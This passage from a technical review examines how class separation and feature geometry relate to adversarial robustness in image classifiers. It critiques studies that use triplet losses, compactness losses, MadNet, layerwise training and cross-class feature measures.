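Ismalej and colleagues computed their main scores in a three-dimensional embedding rather than in the 64 features. They used M-PHATE, which Gigante and colleagues designed to follow a network's hidden units through training. M-PHATE builds a graph, spreads similarity along its links, and then places the points in a few dimensions. In the Ismalej study, the graph links similar clean images to each other, similar perturbed images to each other, and each clean image to its perturbed copy.

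The link between the clean and perturbed copies of image $i$ has weight $e^{-(d_i/\sigma)^2}$, where $d_i$ is the distance between their features and $\sigma$ is the average distance over all images. Dividing by $\sigma$ removes the overall size of the shift in features. Suppose an attack shifts every feature vector by the same amount in the same direction. Every $d_i$ then equals $\sigma$ and every weight is $e^{-1}$, whether the shift is 1 unit or 1,000. The links within each group do not change either, so the embedding is the same in both cases. A displacement measured in the embedding therefore mainly reflects changes in how the perturbed images relate to one another.

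The embedding also makes neighbourhoods look more disturbed than they are. For an undefended network under FGSM at 16/255, about a quarter of perturbed images had their clean original among their ten nearest clean neighbours in the embedding, compared with roughly nine in ten in the original features.

It can change which defence looks best. The table shows the squared MMD under the $L_2$ attack at the largest budget. A lower value means a smaller difference between clean and perturbed images.

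| Training | Accuracy under the $L_2$ attack | MMD², original features | MMD², embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.389 | 0.0089 | 0.0076 |
| $L_2$ | 0.499 | 0.0072 | 0.0076 |
| Max-scaled | 0.248 | 0.0065 | 0.0140 |
| No defence | 0.092 | 0.0152 | 0.0206 |

Of the three defences, the max-scaled one has the lowest accuracy and the lowest MMD in the original features, but the highest MMD in the embedding. The original-feature MMDs of 0.0065 and 0.0072 differ by about as much as results vary between random seeds, so the exact order there is uncertain. Still, this is a better example of a mismatch between geometry and accuracy than the headline result, because every network is tested against the same attack. Under FGSM the mismatch disappears, and MMD in the original features ranks the defences in the same order as accuracy.

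The evidence is weaker than a count of 48 networks implies, because the networks cover only 16 settings with three seeds each, and there are only three defences to rank at any one budget. Two random rankings of three items agree one time in six. All the networks are small and were trained on only 1,000 digits, and all the attacks were single-step. It is an open question whether the agreement under FGSM extends to larger networks and stronger attacks.

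### The size of class regions in 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues used much stronger attacks and networks with a wider range of robustness, but they measured geometry in the space of input images. They used the participation ratio described earlier, which is the effective number of directions in which the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class are spread. For 18 CIFAR-10 networks, they compared this ratio with robust accuracy on RobustBench, measured with AutoAttack at 8/255.

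The ratio fell clearly as robust accuracy rose, from close to its maximum in the standard network to about 250 in the most robust ones, which is still far above the value for real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues found a similar trend on ImageNet, where they used only networks with at least 70% clean accuracy to limit the influence of ordinary performance. None of the networks was trained to shrink these regions, so the trend is not a direct result of optimising the score.

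The relation is loose for individual classes. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratio was 1,397 for dogs but 3,016 for frogs, almost as high as in the standard network. A network can therefore become much more robust overall while some of its class regions still spread over nearly every direction. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the ratio was only 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses. Samples from these three regions looked recognisably like the animals, while most samples from the other networks looked like noise.

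Salvatore and colleagues offer a second correlation as support. The squared distance from a random noise image to a class region was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. But the two results are not independent, because samples that end up close to their starting noise also have a high participation ratio. In a more useful check, they measured distances from photographs of other classes. These were slightly shorter but correlated strongly with the distances from noise, which makes the result more relevant to attacks on real images.

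The confidence threshold of 0.9 is a more serious problem. Standard networks often give test images at least 95% confidence, while robust networks typically give 60% to 70% to the images they classify correctly. Confidence above the threshold is therefore ordinary for a standard network but unusually high for a robust one.

Multiplying the logits by a positive constant can change the region of confident inputs without changing robust accuracy. With two classes, a probability of 0.9 requires a logit gap of about 2.2. If we double all the logits, a gap of 1.1 in the original logits is enough, so the region grows and its participation ratio can change. Some of the trend across the 18 networks could come from such differences in confidence.

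The sampling procedure also varied, because it sometimes needed added noise or momentum to reach the threshold. These additions were mostly needed in the more robust networks and could affect how widely the samples spread.

If the 18 networks were independent, chance would produce a correlation stronger than 0.47 in either direction only about one time in twenty. But they are not independent. The most robust networks on the leaderboard tend to be recent, and many of them were trained on large numbers of synthetic images, so any property that changed steadily over the years would also correlate with robust accuracy. A more informative experiment would vary the training budget in a single design and set the threshold separately for each network, for example at its median confidence on photographs it classifies correctly.

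## Training experiments that force classes apart

Researchers can test whether separability causes robustness by holding the architecture and data fixed, adding a loss term that pushes classes apart, and measuring the change in robust accuracy. Some add the term to adversarial training, which already makes a network fairly robust, while others train on clean images and rely on separation for all robustness.

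### Adding separation to adversarial training

In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Mao, Zhong and colleagues first perturbed 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images of deer and mapped their penultimate features with t-SNE, colouring each image by the wrong label it received. In an undefended network, the deer split into several clusters, one per wrong label, with wide gaps between them. Grouping by predicted label makes some separation inevitable, and t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps. After adversarial training, the clusters were closer together but still distinct.

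To pull the deer back together, they used a triplet loss. Each triplet contains a perturbed image $x'_a$, a clean image $x_p$ of the same class and a clean image $x_n$ of another class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{trip}} = \max\left(0,\; D(x'_a, x_p) - D(x'_a, x_n) + \alpha\right), \qquad D(x,x') = 1 - \frac{|h(x)\cdot h(x')|}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(x')\rVert}$$

The distance $D$ runs from 0 for feature vectors on the same line to 1 for vectors at right angles. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and a perturbed cat lies 0.3 from a clean cat and 0.4 from a clean dog. The loss is 0.1, and training can reduce it by moving the perturbed cat towards the clean cat or away from the dog. Once the perturbed cat is at least 0.2 farther from the dog than from the clean cat, the loss is zero and has no further effect.

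Most images of other classes are already far enough away to add nothing to the triplet loss, so Mao and colleagues chose the nearest one in a small batch as $x_n$. They added this loss to the usual cross-entropy on perturbed images, along with a small penalty on the length of the feature vectors.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the triplet term raised robust accuracy from 45.21% to 50.03% under 20-step PGD with 20 random restarts, while clean accuracy fell from 87.14% to 86.21%. The baseline is probably the Mądry network that scored 44.04% under AutoAttack, since their clean accuracies match. If so, the baseline's robust accuracy was only about 1.2 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, which makes it less likely that PGD greatly overestimated the robustness of the network trained with the triplet term.

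It is harder to tell whether the pull or the push produced the gain. When $x_n$ was a random image of another class, robust accuracy under the restarted attack was 45.55%, barely better than with adversarial training alone. This suggests that most of the gain comes from pushing perturbed images away from the nearest images of other classes. Under a 40-step attack with momentum, however, robust accuracy was 49.63% with the random image and 50.09% with the nearest one, so the choice hardly mattered.

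Mao and colleagues also measured how far misclassified images lie from the clean members of the class they are mistaken for. They divided the average of this distance by the average distance between the clean members themselves, so a ratio of 1 means that the misclassified images are, on average, as close to the class's clean images as those images are to each other. On CIFAR-10, the triplet term raised the ratio from 1.053 to 1.093 and improved accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratio fell slightly, from 0.9949 to 0.9937, but accuracy still rose. Because the ratio covers only misclassified images, it is more useful for judging whether a detector could catch them than for judging how many there are.

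A second approach applies separate losses to an image's immediate surroundings and to its class. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2020) work with an intermediate layer $f$, which lies near the end of the network. Local compactness is the average distance between a clean image and its perturbed copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{local}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x+\delta)\rVert_p$$

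Global compactness compares pairs of images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{global}} = \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[w_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_i) - f(x_j)\rVert_p\right]$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 for two images of the same class and about −0.01 for images of different classes. The loss therefore pulls classes tight and pushes them apart, but the two forces are very unequal. With ten equally common classes, nine pairs in ten are of different classes, and the loss is

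$$0.1\,\bar d_{\mathrm{same}} - 0.009\,\bar d_{\mathrm{diff}}$$

where the two $\bar d$ are average distances. This is positive unless images of different classes are on average about 11 times as far apart as images of the same class. As long as it is positive, a network can lower it by shrinking all its features, which separates nothing.

Bui and colleagues tested the parts on MNIST with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.325, slightly above the 0.3 used in training. Adversarial training alone scored 88.1%. Adding local compactness raised this to 91.43%, and adding global compactness as well raised it to 94.52%. A further term, which encourages smooth predictions and boundaries that run through gaps between clusters, raised it to 94.96%. They did not test global compactness without local compactness, so its 3.09-point gain may depend on having both.

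On CIFAR-10 they also used a stricter attack that targets each wrong label in turn and succeeds if any attempt works. The table gives both groups' results at perturbation budgets of about 8/255.

| Baseline | Added term | Network and data | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Triplet | Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 restarts | 45.21% | 50.03% |
| Adversarial training | Triplet | Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 34.83% | 35.38% |
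| Adversarial training | Triplet | ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | PGD, 20 restarts | 19.25% | 20.47% |
| Adversarial training | Compactness | Residual network, CIFAR-10 | Every wrong label | 41.20% | 41.43% |
| TRADES | Compactness | Residual network, CIFAR-10 | Every wrong label | 35.05% | 37.70% |
| Adversarial training | Compactness | Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Every wrong label | 18.73% | 22.58% |
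| TRADES | Compactness | Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Every wrong label | 18.01% | 26.70% |

Every change is positive, which is some evidence that these terms help, but the gains range from 0.23 to 8.69 points with no consistent pattern. The triplet loss helped the larger CIFAR-10 network more, while the compactness losses helped the smaller one more. The smallest gains could easily come from chance differences between training runs. All of these networks score well below the 73.71% at the top of RobustBench in April 2026, so improvements in other parts of training have mattered far more than these terms.

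Besides separating classes, the terms in both methods keep perturbed features close to clean ones, which directly limits how far an attack can move them. A gain in robust accuracy may therefore come from this lower sensitivity, with better separation as a by-product.

### Separation without adversarial training

In *MadNet*, Rozenberg, Elidan and El-Yaniv (2019) trained on clean images only. They had observed that untargeted CW attacks on a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 tended to change the predicted class from truck to automobile and from dog to cat. In each case the wrong class was the one with the closest mean, so moving neighbouring classes apart should make attacks harder.

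They recognised that distance in feature space means little if small pixel changes produce large feature changes. Their method, maximal adversarial distortion, therefore tries to raise the ratio of separation to sensitivity:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\eta}{\lVert J(x)\rVert}$$

Here $\eta$ is the smallest feature distance between any two images of different classes, and $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels.

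This resembles the margin-Lipschitz bound but is not a guarantee, as Rozenberg and colleagues acknowledge. The Jacobian gives the slope only at $x$, and an attack can succeed without moving the features all the way to those of another class's images. If two classes are at 0 and 10 with a boundary at 5, $\eta$ is 10, but a shift of 5 changes the label. If the boundary is badly placed, an even smaller shift can be enough.

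The training loss takes images in pairs and passes both through the same network. Apart from the constants that average over images and classes, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE} + \left(s - \cos(h(x_1),h(x_2))\right)^2 + \sum_c \sigma_c + 0.01\,\lVert J\rVert$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, $s$ is 1 for a pair from the same class and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma_c$ is the average distance of class $c$'s features from their mean. The second term pushes different classes towards right angles, the third tightens each class, and the last reduces sensitivity.

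Rescaling the features can reduce the last two terms without making the network more robust. If all the features become ten times smaller and the last layer's weights ten times larger, both terms fall tenfold but the network's response to every attack stays the same. An ordinary penalty on large weights limits this rescaling but doesn't rule it out. A penalty on the Jacobian of the logits, or on the spread relative to the distance between means, would be harder to reduce in this way.

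An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, could show whether separation or reduced sensitivity accounts for a gain in robustness. Rozenberg and colleagues evaluated their ablation with the Davies-Bouldin index. For each pair of classes, the sum of their spreads is divided by the distance between their means. The index is the average, over all classes, of each class's largest ratio. A low value means the classes form tight clusters that are far apart.

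Such an index cannot settle the question, because it measures only clean features, not how they change when the pixels change. A more informative experiment would train and attack four networks (one with neither part, one with separation only, one with the Jacobian penalty only, and one with both). If separation alone left robust accuracy unchanged while the Jacobian penalty raised it, the distance between the classes would not be the cause. If combining the two parts raised robust accuracy more than using them separately, that would support the reasoning behind MadNet.

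Rozenberg and colleagues report better results than earlier defences against FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW attacks. Their baseline was a 2019 method by Mustafa and colleagues that holds each class's features inside its own convex region. Their evaluation limits what one can conclude. They measured accuracy on 1,000 images that the network had labelled correctly before the attack, which gives higher figures than robust accuracy over the whole test set. They also ran the PGD and BIM attacks for only ten steps.

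PGD is also unreliable when a separation loss inflates the logits. If a network is trained for separation without adversarial training, its robustness is therefore good evidence that separation causes robustness only when it holds against an ensemble of attacks such as AutoAttack.

### Layer-by-layer training and one-step attacks

A more recent method controls the geometry of every hidden layer. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) train the layers one at a time, freezing each before they move on to the next. Ordinary training uses backpropagation, which adjusts all the layers together to reduce the error at the output. Here, each layer has its own loss:

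$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{layer}} = \left|\frac{d_F}{d_B} - \alpha\right| + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}$$

The numerator $d_F$ measures squared distances between images of different classes, and $d_B$ measures squared distances between images of the same class. The cross-entropy comes from a temporary classifier with random, fixed weights.

This loss penalises a ratio above $\alpha$ as much as one below it, so it does not reward maximal separation. In the theoretical part of the work, $\alpha$ is only 1.1 for average squared distances, but in many dimensions even a ratio this small can mean that the classes are well separated. Suppose each class is Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 100 directions, the width of the hidden layer in that part. Two images of the same class then have an average squared distance of 200. A ratio of 1.1 adds 20 for images of different classes, so the class means are $\sqrt{20}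 \approx 4.5$ standard deviations apart and the overlap is about 1.3%. The same ratio could leave much more overlap if the variance were concentrated in a few directions that also separated the classes.

Ren and colleagues then used FGSM at a strength of 0.15 to attack a small network trained on the digits 0 and 1. On a t-SNE map, the two clusters remained, but the boundary between them became crowded. The crowding matters more for robustness than whether the clusters remain, because a slightly stronger attack could push images near the boundary across it. t-SNE does not preserve density, so comparing the distributions of logit gaps before and after the attack would measure the crowding better.

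The main experiments used fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on MNIST and on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. As FGSM or Gaussian noise grew stronger, accuracy fell more slowly than in a similar network trained by backpropagation, and the deeper layers were the most robust. Ren and colleagues link this to the eigenvalues of the feature covariance. The smaller eigenvalues fell off faster than under backpropagation, which they take as a sign that the network responds more smoothly to its input. However, the eigenvalues describe variation between images, and a network can still be highly sensitive to a perturbation that no ordinary image contains.

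FGSM is too weak to establish robustness here, and Gaussian noise is an even weaker test. Mao and colleagues' undefended MNIST network still classified 34.48% of images correctly under FGSM but none after 40 steps of BIM. Their undefended CIFAR-10 network classified 13.35% correctly under FGSM and none after seven steps of BIM.

Fast adversarial training, which saves time by perturbing each image in a single step, can also produce networks that resist that step without being robust to attacks in general. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) describes how such networks can suddenly lose almost all their robust accuracy, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Layerwise training never uses perturbed images, so it may avoid this failure, but testing whether its advantage is real requires attacks with many steps.

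### Features that classes share

Most separation losses penalize any similarity between classes, but Wei and colleagues argue that some similarity helps. For example, automobiles and trucks both have wheels, and detecting wheels helps a network tell an automobile from a bird, even though it doesn't help distinguish automobiles from trucks.

To measure the use of shared features, they multiply each feature of an image by its weight in the logit of the image's true class. The resulting list shows how much each feature contributes to that logit. They average the lists over the perturbed test images of class $i$ to obtain a vector $A_i$, and then add up the positive cosine similarities between classes:

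$$\mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i\neq j}\max\left(0,\; \frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\lVert A_i\rVert\,\lVert A_j\rVert}\right)$$

With ten classes, this class attribution similarity can range from 0, when no two classes have positively aligned contributions, to 90. Wei and colleagues tracked it over 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Stage | Class attribution similarity | Robust accuracy on test images |
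|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Most robust epoch | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| Last epoch | 9.0 | 42.5% |

The decline after the peak is an example of robust overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on perturbed training images while getting worse on perturbed test images. The network relied less on shared features over the same period. Wei and colleagues found similar declines on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, under $L_2$ attacks and in a vision transformer.

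Their explanation is that ordinary training labels assign all the probability to the correct class, so a wheel detector that raises the truck logit on a picture of an automobile adds to the loss. Once the loss is small, the network can reduce it further by dropping the detector and memorising features found in only one class. Softer labels, which leave some probability for similar classes, should make this less likely. When a second network supplied such labels, the similarity measure and robust accuracy changed little after the peak.

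A small linear model shows how training can discard something useful. There are three classes. Class $i$ has a feature $E_i$ of its own, and feature $C_j$ appears in both classes other than $j$. Each feature is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in the classes that have it, and is zero elsewhere. The classifier computes

$$z_i = w_1E_i + w_2\sum_{j\neq i} C_j$$

For an input from class 1, the logit gap to class 2 is $w_1(E_1-E_2) + w_2(C_2-C_1)$. An attacker who can change each feature by $\epsilon$ lowers this gap by $2\epsilon(w_1+w_2)$, so the chance that it stays positive is

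$$\Phi\left(\frac{(w_1+w_2)(\mu-2\epsilon)}{\sigma\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}}\right)$$

When $\epsilon < \mu/2$, this chance rises as $w_2$ grows from 0 to $w_1$, because the shared feature provides a second, independent clue.

The training loss in the model is the attacked gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one, plus a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, its average is

$$-w_1(\mu-2\epsilon) \;-\; w_2\left(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi} - 2\epsilon\right)$$

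The extra $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$ arises because each of the two wrong classes has one shared feature in this input, and the loss uses the larger of the two. If $\epsilon$ exceeds $(\mu-\sigma/\sqrt\pi)/2$, a positive $w_2$ increases the loss, so training sets $w_2$ to zero.

With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the threshold is about 0.36. At $\epsilon=0.4$, training drops the shared features, and the correct class scores higher than a given wrong class for 66% of inputs. Giving the shared features the same weight as the others would raise this to 71%.

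The measurements from real networks are less decisive. The network at epoch 10 relied more on shared features than the network at the end, but its robust accuracy was 5.6 points lower. Robustness therefore depends on more than the similarity score. Robustness and similarity both fell after the peak, but they could have a common cause, such as memorisation of the training images. An experiment that penalised only the loss of shared features and kept everything else unchanged would test the explanation more directly.

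The finding still creates a problem for losses that aim for right angles. ReLU features cannot be negative, so two feature vectors at right angles have no active feature in common, because any feature active in both would make their dot product positive. If MadNet's cosine term reached its target exactly in a ReLU network, the classes would share no features and the similarity measure would be zero. Activations that allow small negative values make this constraint less strict. The triplet loss is also less strict, because it becomes zero once the gap reaches $\alpha$.

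### How far apart should cats and dogs be?

Robust networks seem to keep some classes closer together than others. In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) compared linear versions of standard and adversarially trained networks. They removed the activation functions and batch normalisation and replaced maximum pooling with average pooling. This left a linear map from pixels to logits, with one weight vector per class.

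In networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, these vectors formed two groups, one for the six animal classes and one for the four vehicle classes. Cosine similarities were close to +1 within each group and close to −1 between them. Standard networks did not show this pattern clearly. Bai and colleagues found similar groups in other image datasets, and even in an adversarially trained linear classifier.

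The linear map is only a rough summary of a deep network. If cats and dogs had exactly the same direction in it, the map could not distinguish them, so the nonlinear parts must account for much of the network's ability to tell them apart. But the original networks showed a milder version of the same pattern. The means of similar classes were closer together in their feature space after adversarial training than after standard training.

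This arrangement differs from the equal angles of neural collapse, which Su and colleagues found in adversarially trained networks on their training images. The two results may describe different images or different stages of training. Su and colleagues trained until the networks fitted every perturbed training image, and the work on shared features suggests that similarities between classes fade as networks approach that fit.

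Bai and colleagues used their observation to design a training penalty that pulls together the outputs for classes in the same group, and they report that it improved robustness. A separation loss would instead push pairs such as cats and dogs apart. However, they took the groups from a network that was already robust and used the penalty alongside adversarial training, so the grouping did not produce the robustness by itself.

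Equal separation can be a poor target, as this example shows. Suppose the closest cat and dog images are 2 units apart in pixel space, the closest cat and ship images are 8 units apart, and the feature boundaries lie halfway between classes. The table compares two arrangements, assuming that each has the smallest sensitivity $L_h$ that could produce it and that this sensitivity applies everywhere.

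| Arrangement | Cat-dog feature distance | Cat-ship feature distance | Minimum $L_h$ | Guaranteed radius against dog | Guaranteed radius against ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal distances | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Distances in proportion to pixels | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 4 |

Moving cats and dogs four times further apart in feature space does not make them harder to confuse, because the network must become four times as sensitive to changes in the image. If it becomes more sensitive everywhere, the guarantee against confusing either class with ships also shrinks. A network could avoid this by becoming more sensitive only between cats and dogs, but the extra separation would still bring no benefit. This reasoning suggests that a separation loss should set larger target distances for classes whose images differ more, and that pushing classes beyond those targets requires a matching limit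 on sensitivity.
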